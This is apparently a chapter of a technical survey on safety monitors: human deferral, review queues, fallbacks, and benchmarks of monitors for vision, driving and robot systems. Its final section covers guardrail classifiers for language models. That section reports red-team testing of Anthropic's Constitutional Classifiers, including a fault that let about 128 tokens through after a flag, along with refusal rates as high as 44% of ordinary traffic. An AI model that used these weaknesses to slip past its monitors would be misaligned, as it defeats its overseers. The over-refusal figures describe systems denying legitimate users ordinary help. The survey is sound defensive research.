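Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the combined system makes the fewest errors if it hands over a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also allow for a cost of asking. If the model is right with probability *p*, the person is right with probability *q*, and asking costs *a*, the system should ask when

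(1 − *q*) + *a* < 1 − *p*.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1, the model has an 85% chance of reading a scan correctly, and asking a doctor adds a loss of 0.02. If the doctor has a 95% chance of being correct, the expected loss is 0.07 from asking and 0.15 from relying on the model, so the system should ask. If the scan is so blurred that the doctor's chance is only 86%, the expected loss from asking rises to 0.16, and the system should use the model's answer. The model's chance of being correct is the same in both cases, so its confidence alone can't determine whether to ask. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expected loss from asking has the same value *c* for every input.

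This research studies a reject policy with a person as the fallback, where the person does the task in place of the model. The same comparison works for a human-decided override if *q* is the person's chance of correctly admitting or refusing the flagged input.

Researchers disagree about whether to train the model and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag argue for joint training with an invented example in which the data fall into two groups. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, but the model is too simple to fit both groups. A model trained alone tries to fit all the data and does badly on both. If it trains with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a model is weakest on the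 cases it usually hands over, so the system does badly when the experts are unavailable. For a safety monitor, their objection seems stronger, since the model may have to handle flagged inputs when reviewers are overwhelmed.

Alves and colleagues also dropped the assumptions that all errors cost the same and that experts have unlimited time. In fraud detection, missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer have different costs. And if one analyst is better than everyone else, the simple rule would send that analyst every case. Their system predicts each analyst's chance of error on each case, then assigns the whole batch to minimize the total cost within each analyst's limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

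### A million inputs

A larger example allows a comparison of all three responses. A monitor checks a million inputs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are hazardous. It misses 10% of the hazardous inputs and flags 1% of the harmless ones, which gives 900 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms. Only about one in 12 of the 10,890 flags is correct. At two minutes per flag, one person would need 363 hours, or about nine working weeks, to review them all.

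| Response to flagged inputs | Hazardous inputs that pass | Legitimate inputs lost | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 100 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Override, reviewer always right | 100 | 0 | 363 |
| Override, reviewer right on 95% | 145 | 500 | 363 |
| Override, reviewer right on 90% | 190 | 999 | 363 |
| Override, reviewer right on 80% | 280 | 1,998 | 363 |
| Override, reviewer approves everything | 1,000 | 0 | 363 |

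The monitor never flags a hundred hazards, so they get through whichever response is used. The figure for the continue policy is a worst case, since a warning or extra caution may prevent some of the harm.

The three middle rows are for a reviewer who is equally good at recognising hazardous and harmless inputs. Real reviewers may not be, and their overall accuracy can be misleading because so few of the flagged inputs are hazardous. A reviewer who approves everything is right on 92% of the flags. One who recognises 99% of the harmless inputs but only 60% of the hazardous ones is right on 96%, yet lets 460 hazards through in total, far more than the reviewer who is right on 80% of each. A designer therefore has to measure accuracy on hazardous and harmless inputs separately, on the actual task.

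A reviewer's accuracy can also change during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated reviewers who improve as they warm up and then get worse as they tire. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Their system considers how many cases a person has already handled when deciding whether to send another. It outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy, but the reviewers were simulated, with accuracy curves based on general research into mental fatigue.

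To choose among the responses, the designer needs costs again. Let a lost legitimate input cost 1, a review 0.1, and a hazard that passes *H*. With a reviewer who is right on 90% of flags, the totals are:

- Continue: 1,000*H*
- Reject: 100*H* + 9,990
- Override: 190*H* + 999 + 1,089

Continuing is best if *H* is below about 2.6, asking a person is best if it is between about 2.6 and 88, and rejecting is best if it is higher. If the reviewer is right in only 80% of cases, asking is best only when *H* is between about 4.3 and 38.

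So a fallible reviewer is most useful for hazards of moderate severity, although the common instinct is to have a person decide the most dangerous cases. When one passed hazard does as much harm as a few hundred lost inputs, the 90 hazards that the reviewer wrongly approves do more harm than the reviewer prevents by rescuing inputs. This conclusion holds only if rejection is safe, and it often isn't.

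Judging by the same figures, a system can probably use more than one threshold. It could process and log inputs with slightly raised scores, send those with higher scores to a person, and reject those with the highest scores.

### When flags arrive faster than people can review them

Flags don't arrive at regular intervals, so some have to wait even when the reviewer has enough hours in total. The simplest model of this, which mathematicians call M/M/1, has one reviewer, flags that arrive at random and independently, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If λ flags arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, the average time from a flag's arrival to the decision is

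1 / (μ − λ) hours.

A reviewer who needs two minutes per flag can handle 30 an hour. If 24 flags arrive an hour, each takes an average of 10 minutes from arrival to the end of review. At 29 an hour, the average is a full hour, and at 30 or more, the backlog keeps growing. At 29 an hour, the reviewer still has a little free time during quiet spells, but can't use it to review flags that haven't arrived yet.

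Suppose the million inputs arrive over a 30-day month and one person is always on duty. The monitor then flags about 15 inputs an hour, and each waits an average of 4 minutes from flag to decision. If the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%, the monitor flags 20,880 inputs, or 29 an hour, and the average wait rises to an hour. Nearly all of the inputs that wait are legitimate. The delay could be longer in practice because flags often aren't independent; for example, a faulty scanner can produce a hundred in a morning.

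*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which concerns the review of AI output, states the basic limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* the time a proper review takes, and *C* the reviewers' available time. If the condition fails, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. Less thorough review is harder to notice. A reviewer who cuts the time per case from two minutes to one can handle 60 cases an hour, so with 29 arriving each hour, the average time from arrival to decision falls from an hour to about two minutes. But if the faster reviews reduce accuracy from 90% to 80%, 280 hazards pass in the original example instead of 190.

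A better-designed system asks less often when reviewers are busy. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents an algorithm for social platforms that weighs misclassified posts, harm from unreviewed posts, and delays when the review team is congested. Saketos and colleagues compare the expected penalty for a model error with the total penalty for asking, including the delay to later cases. In their main tests, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for asking, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case, and the expert finished a case in 35% of rounds. If waiting carried no penalty, the system should ask whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%. The waiting penalty lowers that limit to at most 69% under their formula, and the limit falls further as the backlog grows.

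The queue holds eight cases. When it is full, the system uses the model's answer, so the override becomes a continue policy just when flags are most frequent. That may be acceptable for exam questions, but for a serious hazard the designer would want to reject the overflow. The designer should decide this in advance, just as they would decide whether a monitor fails open or closed.

Asking an expert also shows whether the model was right, a benefit that the simpler rules leave out. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, expert review is the only source of this feedback. If a few lucky results make a certain confidence level look reliable, the system stops sending cases at that level for review, so no later review can correct the mistake. Their algorithm therefore uses a lower estimate of the model's accuracy than the results so far suggest, until enough reviews have come in.

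### What the system does after a rejection

Chow's *c* reduces everything that happens after a rejection to a single number, which can obscure important details. For example, the patient still needs a referral, and a car keeps moving after its monitor rejects a camera image. Ferreira and colleagues list the fallbacks designers have tried and several of the conditions in which they fail.

The most common fallback is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect model. In the neural simplex architecture, for example, a high-performance learned controller runs the system until a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, and then a simple controller that engineers trust takes over. Switching is unsafe if the simple controller relies on the same faulty perception, as when a basic steering program gets the position of the road from the model that the monitor has just rejected. Ferreira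 and colleagues point out that for systems that depend on cameras, it is often hard to build a controller that can perceive its surroundings without machine learning.

Designers of such systems therefore often fall back on an emergency stop. Stopping suits a slow robot in a warehouse, but it can be dangerous for a car on a motorway with traffic behind it. Weiss and Tonella describe a gentler version, in which the car turns on its warning lights and slows to a safe stop. False alarms matter more here than with a referral letter. If a car's monitor checks ten images a second and has a false alarm rate of 1%, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, so a single flag can't be enough to trigger a stop.

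Another fallback is to hand control back to a person. This works well at the clinic, where a doctor can read the scan an hour later. It is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, because a driver who wasn't steering must first understand what is happening. The driver has only one case to handle, so the queue calculation doesn't apply, but there may be only a second or two to respond.

The system can also try to repair the input and run the model again. Programs can remove haze, correct the exposure or fill in damaged parts of an image, but the system must first identify what is wrong. Repair doesn't help when the image is clear and the content is the problem. A model with no category for dogs can't label one correctly, however sharp the picture. Repair can also introduce errors. A program that fills in missing pixels only estimates them, so it may replace a pedestrian with empty road, and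 the repaired image might then look normal enough to pass the monitor.

A backup sensor avoids the guessing and works well when a camera breaks. It is unsafe when the same conditions affect both sensors, as when fog obscures the view of two cameras. It also fails when the model can't interpret the scene correctly. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck, a familiar object in an unfamiliar position, and note that neither noise removal nor a second sensor solves that problem. They advise that the system shouldn't count on getting a better prediction after it detects a wholly new kind of object.

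Some fallbacks lose only part of the answer. A model that can't distinguish a car from a truck could report "vehicle", which may be enough for a decision to brake. A customer-facing service can ask the user for more information, and a language-model service can pass the request to a weaker model. A partial answer is unsafe when the missing detail determines the right action, as when the system must distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles.

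The designer therefore has to choose the fallback before the threshold. At the clinic, rejection takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, so *c* is small and the monitor can reject freely. For a car on a motorway, the same flag might lead to a stop in moving traffic, which may be the safer choice only when there is much more doubt about the model.

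## Tests on vision and control systems

The calculations above assumed a miss rate and a false alarm rate for the monitor, but a designer has to measure them. This requires deciding which inputs the monitor should have flagged, and researchers disagree about that.

### Whether monitors flag the inputs that models get wrong

Many tests mix familiar and unfamiliar images and count how many of the unfamiliar ones the monitor flags. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) ran a broad test of this kind in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They made 79 datasets from photographs of traffic signs and everyday objects, covering five threats: new kinds of object, images altered by an attacker, noise, severe sensor faults, and changed conditions such as snow.

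The researchers tested three monitors on a small network that classified the images. The first flagged images that it could not reconstruct accurately. The second recorded the range of the network's internal signals during training and flagged images that produced signals outside that range. The third flagged images on which the network's adjusted confidence was low.

The researchers scored the monitors on a scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right). No monitor scored above 0.23 on new kinds of object. Scores for the other threats varied widely. The monitor that rebuilt images scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on traffic signs in heavy fog. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that, overall, the monitors were no more accurate than random flagging.

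They also simulated a reject policy. On familiar traffic signs, the network scored 0.96 on the same scale without a monitor and between 0.50 and 0.64 with one. The fastest monitor took about 25 milliseconds per image, 35 times as long as the network.

The thresholds probably explain some of these poor results. The researchers set them using only familiar images, because a designer can't know in advance which unfamiliar ones will arrive. In two tests, the confidence monitor flagged at least 99% of the familiar traffic signs, so its threshold was clearly wrong, and the same score might have done better with a different threshold. The classifier was also very small, with about 100,000 parameters.

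Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that a monitor should aim to catch the model's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. To find out how much the two targets differ, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using datasets where they already knew which images were unfamiliar. They then compared its flags with the actual errors of two kinds of network on 27 datasets.

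When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, every flag was correct, since a network can't name a class it has never learned. But in a typical test the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, which were on familiar images. It missed more errors under changed conditions and attacks, and also flagged many images that the networks had classified correctly. For example, brightening the images lowered one network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points but left more than 80% of its answers right. A monitor that flagged all of these images would discard at least four correct answers for every error it caught.

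The choice of target also changed the ranking of six real monitors, so the best detector of unfamiliar images may not be the best detector of errors. Guérin and colleagues suggest improving monitors simply by fitting them only to training images that the model classifies correctly. Designers usually include the few that it misclassifies, so the monitor treats these as normal. Removing them raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its flags that were correct.

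Newer tests on medical images suggest that detectors have improved but that the two targets still differ. The lung-scan monitor from 2025 had a lower false alarm rate than most of the 2021 monitors, although the tasks are not directly comparable. In 2026, *Picking the Right Image to Classify* still reported errors that raised no alarm, and Badea and colleagues found false alarms caused by harmless changes.

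### Scoring the model and the monitor together

Separate scores for the model and the monitor can mislead even when the tester has chosen the right target. The model's accuracy covers all inputs, including those whose answers the system will discard. The monitor's score doesn't measure how many errors remain in the answers the system uses.

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, therefore measure the pair. They report the model's accuracy *A* on the inputs that the monitor accepts, together with the share *C* of inputs that it accepts. *C* is the coverage of selective prediction, and *A* is 1 minus the selective risk. For a single figure, they use the harmonic mean,

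*S* = 2 / (1/*A* + 1/*C*),

which is high only if both are high. A monitor that accepts one very easy image and rejects the rest has perfect accuracy but a score near zero.

One study tested monitors that use the model's own uncertainty on four image tasks. It set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate on ordinary images, because designers have no representative sample of future failures. All the monitors raised accuracy on the accepted inputs, in some cases by very little. Monitors that combined several separately trained networks did best on average, but none was best on every task.

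A monitor that raises accuracy can also reject many inputs that the classifier would have read correctly, as happened in a test on corrupted images of handwritten digits. Without a monitor, the classifier read 74% of them correctly. With a monitor set to allow 10% false alarms on ordinary digits, accuracy on the accepted images rose to 96%, but the monitor accepted only 48% of them. For every 1,000 corrupted digits, errors fell from 260 to about 19, while the monitor rejected 520 digits, including about 280 that the classifier had read correctly. It therefore rejected about 38% of the correctly read corrupted digits, nearly four times the false alarm rate the designer had chosen.

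A looser threshold, which allowed 1% false alarms on ordinary digits, accepted 82% of the corrupted ones. Accuracy on those accepted was 84%, which means about 130 errors per 1,000 corrupted digits. The looser threshold still has the higher combined score, 0.83 against 0.64, because the score gives accuracy and acceptance equal weight. Weiss and Tonella offer a version with adjustable weights, but the designer has to choose the weight, just as Chow's rule requires the designer to set a cost of rejection.

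These findings are much more favourable to monitors than those of the 2021 benchmark, partly because the test is easier to pass. Any score that predicts errors even slightly better than chance will raise accuracy on the accepted inputs. The benchmark also tested whether monitors could recognise unfamiliar images, while Weiss and Tonella tested only whether monitors could recognise doubtful answers.

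### An emergency brake with two networks on one processor

A monitor in a car can classify inputs accurately and still reduce safety, for example by slowing down the component it is meant to protect. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied this problem on a real embedded computer, using images from a simulated car. One network, the object detector, finds vehicles and pedestrians in the camera image. A second network, the monitor, detects out-of-distribution images, which in this study are images with heavy rain. Either network can trigger the brake.

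The monitor runs beside the object detector, and its alarm goes straight to the fallback. But both networks share a graphics processor that can run only one of them at a time. The researchers always ran the monitor first, because the object detector would otherwise have taken nearly all the available time. The monitor therefore delays the object detector as an inline monitor would, though it can't keep images from reaching the detector. At four images a second, both networks have to finish within 250 milliseconds. If either misses this deadline, the system discards its unfinished work.

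The researchers define risk as the sum, over all hazardous events *E*, of each event's probability times its severity:

*R* = Σ *P*(*E*) × *S*(*E*).

They consider two events. In a missed hazard, the car does not react to an obstacle. This can lead to a head-on collision, so they give it a severity of 3. In needless braking, the car brakes on a clear road and another vehicle may hit it from behind, so they give it a severity of 1.

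The probabilities come from a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the smaller failures that could cause it. Without a monitor, the car misses a hazard if the object detector overlooks the obstacle or misses its deadline. With a monitor, the car misses the hazard only if the monitor also raises no alarm on the same image, either because it classifies the image as familiar or because it misses its own deadline. A single alarm from either network on a clear road causes needless braking, even if the alarm is correct, such as when the monitor detects heavy rain.

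A monitor therefore makes missed hazards less likely and needless braking more likely, and it takes processor time from the object detector. The researchers searched for the combination of image sizes, thresholds and monitor type that had the lowest total risk while keeping average processor use at or below that of the object detector alone.

| System | Images per second | Calculated risk | Average processor use |
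|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 4 | 0.634 | 92.5% |
| With monitor | 3 | 0.274 | 66.5% |
| With monitor | 4 | 0.210 | 92.3% |
| With monitor | 5 | no workable design | – |

Yuhas and Easwaran report a risk reduction of 42.3%, which matches the absolute drop from 0.634 to 0.210. Relative to the original risk, the reduction is about 67%.

At four images a second, the best design used a smaller image for the object detector, 160 pixels square instead of 192, to leave time for the monitor. It also lowered the detector's threshold for reporting an object. Each network's best settings depend on the other's, so a designer can't tune them separately. A monitor that rebuilt the whole image did worse than one that only compressed it, because it missed too many deadlines. Slowing to three images a second gave the networks more time but did not reduce the risk further, because their accuracy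 was then the limiting factor.

### The assumptions behind the braking result

The risk calculation assumes that the two networks' errors are independent when both finish in time. Yuhas and Easwaran justify this assumption on the grounds that they trained the networks separately. But the training images for both came from the same video clips, and both networks process the same camera image.

As in the clinic example, more hazards would get through than calculated if the object detector and the monitor tend to miss the same ones. Fewer could get through if heavy rain causes most of the detector's mistakes and the monitor recognises rain.

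A good monitor should raise more alarms when the model is wrong, so its alarms should not be independent of the model's errors. The assumption that they are independent also means that a device triggering the brake at random would lower the calculated risk as much as a rain detector, provided it did so as often and took as long. The study compares the monitor only with having no monitor, so it's unclear how much of the reduction comes from recognising rain and how much from braking more often.

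The car seems to brake very often. Most of the remaining risk of 0.210 came from needless braking, which has a severity of 1, so more than 10% of images must have triggered it. At four images a second, the car would receive at least one needless braking command every two and a half seconds on average. An ordinary drive would probably produce fewer alarms, because eight of the dataset's ten levels of rain counted as unfamiliar, but in a long storm the car might hardly move.

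The researchers also assume that a missed deadline triggers no action, so both networks fail open. They chose this to limit needless braking. The object detector takes longer when it finds more objects, so it is probably most likely to miss its deadline on a crowded street, where the car may most need to brake. If a missed deadline triggered the brake instead, the car would not miss hazards this way, but it would stop needlessly whenever the computer was late on a clear road.

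The printed formulas treat missed deadlines inconsistently. For the object detector alone, every missed deadline counts as a missed hazard, even if the road is clear, but for the combined system, a missed deadline counts only if there is an obstacle. If the researchers used the formulas as printed, they overstated the risk without a monitor and therefore the benefit of adding one.

Finally, the calculation treats each image as a separate event. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 3.5 metres between images, so missing an obstacle in one image need not cause a crash. If the system missed an obstacle on 20% of images independently, it would miss the obstacle in four consecutive images only 0.16% of the time. But rain that hides an obstacle in one image probably hides it in the next. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that the assumption fails in practice and leave the problem to future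 work.

### When further training makes a monitor less effective

If a monitor's success rate did not depend on the system it monitored, engineers could measure it once and reuse the figure. A car's crash rate would equal the rate at which its driving software gets into danger multiplied by the share of dangers that the monitor fails to resolve. Any improvement that made the software get into danger less often would then reduce the crash rate by the same proportion.

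*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this reasoning in a driving simulator. A neural network learned to drive by trial and error, and the researchers saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. All five drove with the same monitor, which used a laser rangefinder (LiDAR) and conventional code to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked when a crash was near. The monitor had its own sensor and no machine learning, so it followed the usual advice for avoiding common-cause failures.

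Each version drove 2,400 trips, covering 150 routes at four levels of traffic with four random variations of each. The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the same trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the original crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and changed everything that followed.

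The table compares the second and fifth versions in normal traffic and with twice as many vehicles.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

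In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. The monitor prevented 60% of the fifth version's crashes, but it would have had to prevent 66% to make that version as safe as the second with the monitor.

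Averaged over all traffic levels, the fifth version with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. If Terrosi and colleagues had reused the monitor's success rate from the second version, they would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The monitor reduced crashes for every version, and the fifth version was safer than the first when both used it. The researchers say the result proves that the effect can occur, but they don't claim it is common. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about every three and a half kilometres, so their car was far from roadworthy. A better-trained network, or the same network after another round of training, might behave differently.

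The result still undermines safety arguments that rely on a monitor's past performance. Developers update driving software often, and after each update they would have to test the car and its monitor together. This is much more work than testing the new software alone, and the testing gets harder as crashes become rarer.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Neither of these cars had a fallback other than braking. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that can hand control to a simpler controller, on a real pendulum and a small rover. In both cases, they divided one chip into two isolated parts. One runs the neural network, and the other runs the monitor and the simple controller. Only the second, safer part can send commands to the motors, so the network's commands have to pass through it. This makes the arrangement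 a parallel check with held output.

The monitor checks the state of the machine rather than looking for unfamiliar inputs or doubtful answers, so it can respond to a dangerous movement whatever caused it. This is possible because the designers can define danger using measurable quantities, such as an angle or a distance.

In the pendulum experiment, a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright at its end. The researchers calculated a region of angles and speeds from which the simple controller can bring the pole back to balance. They defined an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of this region. The neural network has control until the index reaches 1. The simple controller then takes over until the index drops below 0.1. The gap between these two limits stops the system from switching back and forth. The region has to be calculated for the simple controller,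 because the handover helps only if that controller can still restore balance.

In a demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum, and the network's commands made it less stable. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum, and then returned control to the network. Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond. The full cycle, including the neural network, took up to 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit. Unlike in the braking study, the monitor can switch to the simple controller if the network misses its deadline.

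The guarantee has a gap because a sufficiently bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state instead of checking the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because the time limits were tight, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments.

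The rover drove along a corridor about 20 metres long, using LiDAR to measure its distance from walls and obstacles. The monitor defined three zones around obstacles. It limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

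The researchers ran the rover towards a wall at its top speed, about 3 metres per second, to check that the zones left enough room to brake. They also threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, one LiDAR cycle. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

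They recorded no false alarms or misses, but the corridor was only about two metres wide, so they had made the side zones small to avoid constant false stops. They considered this safe because the network could not request more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover completed the run anyway, which is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough at the higher speed. The network and the monitor also depend on the same LiDAR, so a fault that made obstacles look farther away could mislead both.

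Checks on a machine's state avoid much of the uncertainty of detecting unfamiliar images. These checks can't replace that detection where no sensor measures the danger directly, as when a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

### How fast a monitor can run on small hardware

In such cases, a designer may still need a monitor that processes images, and it has to run on the machine's own computer. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) tried to speed up two such monitors on the small computers of toy-sized robot cars by shrinking the images, removing the colour and using less precise arithmetic.

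One monitor detected rain and unusual brightness, and the other detected unusual motion between successive images. The changes cut the first monitor's response time by 37.5% and the second's by 51.2%. The AUC, which here measures how well a monitor separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, fell by 3.5% for the first and 0.7% for the second.

On the graphics processor, the less precise arithmetic often made the rain monitor slower, probably because the computer spent time converting the numbers. Shrinking the images could also remove information the monitor needed. With colour images only 26 pixels square, it still detected unusual brightness well, with an AUC of 0.82, but its AUC for rain was 0.5, no better than guessing. Yuhas and colleagues combined the results for the two conditions using a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when either result is poor, because an ordinary average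 would have hidden this failure.

Processing time is only part of the delay. The rain monitor combined its scores from the last 20 images, which spans one second at 20 images per second. This makes one odd image less likely to trigger an alarm, but the monitor may need several rainy images before it raises one.

A monitor that uses a model's internal signals avoids processing the image a second time. *EFFECT* (Stammler, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for comparing such monitors, which are meant to run in parallel with the model. The framework records signals from chosen layers of an existing network, without retraining it, then measures each monitor's accuracy, processing time and memory use. The researchers tested combinations of seven ways to classify the signals and five ways to reduce them to a common size, though not all combinations were possible.

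On one of the two image classifiers in the study, a small neural network was the most accurate monitor, distinguishing normal from abnormal images 90% of the time. A simple distance, which measures how far the signals are from their usual average, reached 85% and was the fastest method and used the least memory. On the other classifier, a statistical distance that also accounts for how the signals vary together reached 93%, while the best result for the simple distance was 78%. The fastest method may therefore be accurate enough for one model but not for another.

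The classifier had labelled all the normal images in this test correctly, so the test couldn't show whether a monitor would catch errors on familiar images, the kind of error that even Guérin and colleagues' perfect detector missed. Some of the abnormal images were pure white noise, which a working camera is unlikely to produce and which the monitors recognised most easily. Stammler and colleagues measured speed on a powerful workstation processor. The times will be different on a car's computer, though the relative times may be similar.

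### What simulation and laboratory rigs cannot show

None of these tests measured the harm that false alarms cause. Yuhas and Easwaran assigned needless braking a severity of 1 and did not simulate the vehicle behind. In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor could not cause crashes, because it could brake only just before a crash that would have happened anyway. During the rest of each trip, it raised false alerts on 0.4 to 1% of the simulator's steps, which at ten steps a second averages one every 10 to 25 seconds. A real car that braked hard at each of these alerts in traffic might cause more crashes than the monitor prevented.

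Simulated conditions can also leave out much of what makes real conditions dangerous. In both studies by Yuhas and colleagues, software added rain to images taken in dry conditions. This changed the images, but it did not make the road slippery, leave drops on the lens or make other drivers slow down. A monitor may also learn to detect the artificial effect instead of rain. Simulation can supply millions of kilometres of driving, but it includes only the hazards that its developers thought to add.

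Physical rigs use real sensors and motors, but only in a few situations. Several completed runs along one corridor show very little about a rover's rare failures. If a system has no accidents in *n* independent trials, the highest plausible accident rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Thirty perfect runs are therefore compatible with an accident rate of one in ten. To show that a car crashes less than once per million kilometres, engineers would have to drive it about three million kilometres without a crash. Given Terrosi and colleagues' result, they could not safely assume that this evidence still applies after they retrain the driving software.

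The tests also leave out the people some of these systems depend on. The rover could not continue after an emergency stop until an operator acknowledged the stop, but the experiments did not measure how long this took or whether the operator checked the corridor first.

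## Tests of classifiers that guard language models

Engineers can define danger for a rover's monitor as a distance, but no sensor measures whether text is dangerous. Companies that run language models therefore guard them with a classifier, often a smaller language model trained to score how harmful text is.

The classifier can read the user's request, the model's answer, or both. Blocking a request before the model starts also saves the company the cost of generating an answer. Checking the answer can catch harmful output from a harmless request. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by a firm that tests AI models, gives the example of an innocent prompt that leads an image generator to produce an inappropriate picture. A classifier that reads both can judge an answer whose meaning depends on the question. Each of these checks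 misses some harm, so developers usually combine several safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Most chat services stream their answers, showing each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. *PGuard* (2026) points out that a verdict on the finished answer comes too late, because the user has already seen the text. Unless the service holds text back, an output classifier can only cut off the part of a streamed answer that hasn't appeared yet.

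Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, an answer has 500 tokens, and a check takes 0.2 seconds. If the service holds the whole answer until the check is done, the user waits 10.2 seconds to see any text. If it checks one sentence of 25 tokens at a time, the first sentence appears after 0.7 seconds, and the rest follows at normal speed as long as the checks keep up. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each finished sentence while the model writes the next, and releases only the sentences that pass, so it is a parallel check with output held one sentence at a time.

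Shorter pieces reduce the wait but give the classifier less to judge. *SentGuard* reports that checks on single tokens give unstable verdicts and many false alarms. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes part of this problem to the classifier not seeing the rest of the answer. For example, a sentence that names a poison might come from a first-aid leaflet, but a classifier that can't see the next sentence may block it.

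*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are, instead of waiting for a violation to appear. In the paper's tests, the classifier intervened in time more often and missed fewer harmful answers than a comparable monitor that looked for the point where harm begins. However, such a classifier can stop an answer over harmful text that the model would never have written.

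### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the most detailed tests of such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They started with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model wrote training examples for each category, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and train again.

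The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops generating the answer.

The researchers trained the output classifier by comparing its estimate at each token with the correct label for the whole answer. They gradually replaced the current estimate in this comparison with the highest estimate so far in the answer. This matches how the system works in use, where one high estimate ends the answer.

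The protection an output classifier gives depends on how quickly the system stops an answer once it is flagged. During tests with paid outsiders, one report seemed to show that a tester had defeated the safeguards completely. The researchers then found that the classifier had flagged the answer, but a software fault had let the system send up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the flag.

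The version the outsiders tested was too strict for normal use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. On a sample of the testers' requests, Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% when it had only its safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It blocked more than 95% of a new set of automated attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

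That increase amounts to 19 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers* describes it as not statistically significant. It is an average over all subjects, and refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. This version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to the wider set of weapons, the false alarm rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

### What changed in the 2026 version

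*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the request and then the answer as the model writes it, so it judges each part of the answer in the context of the request. The system needed about 50% more compute because a larger classifier had to read every answer.

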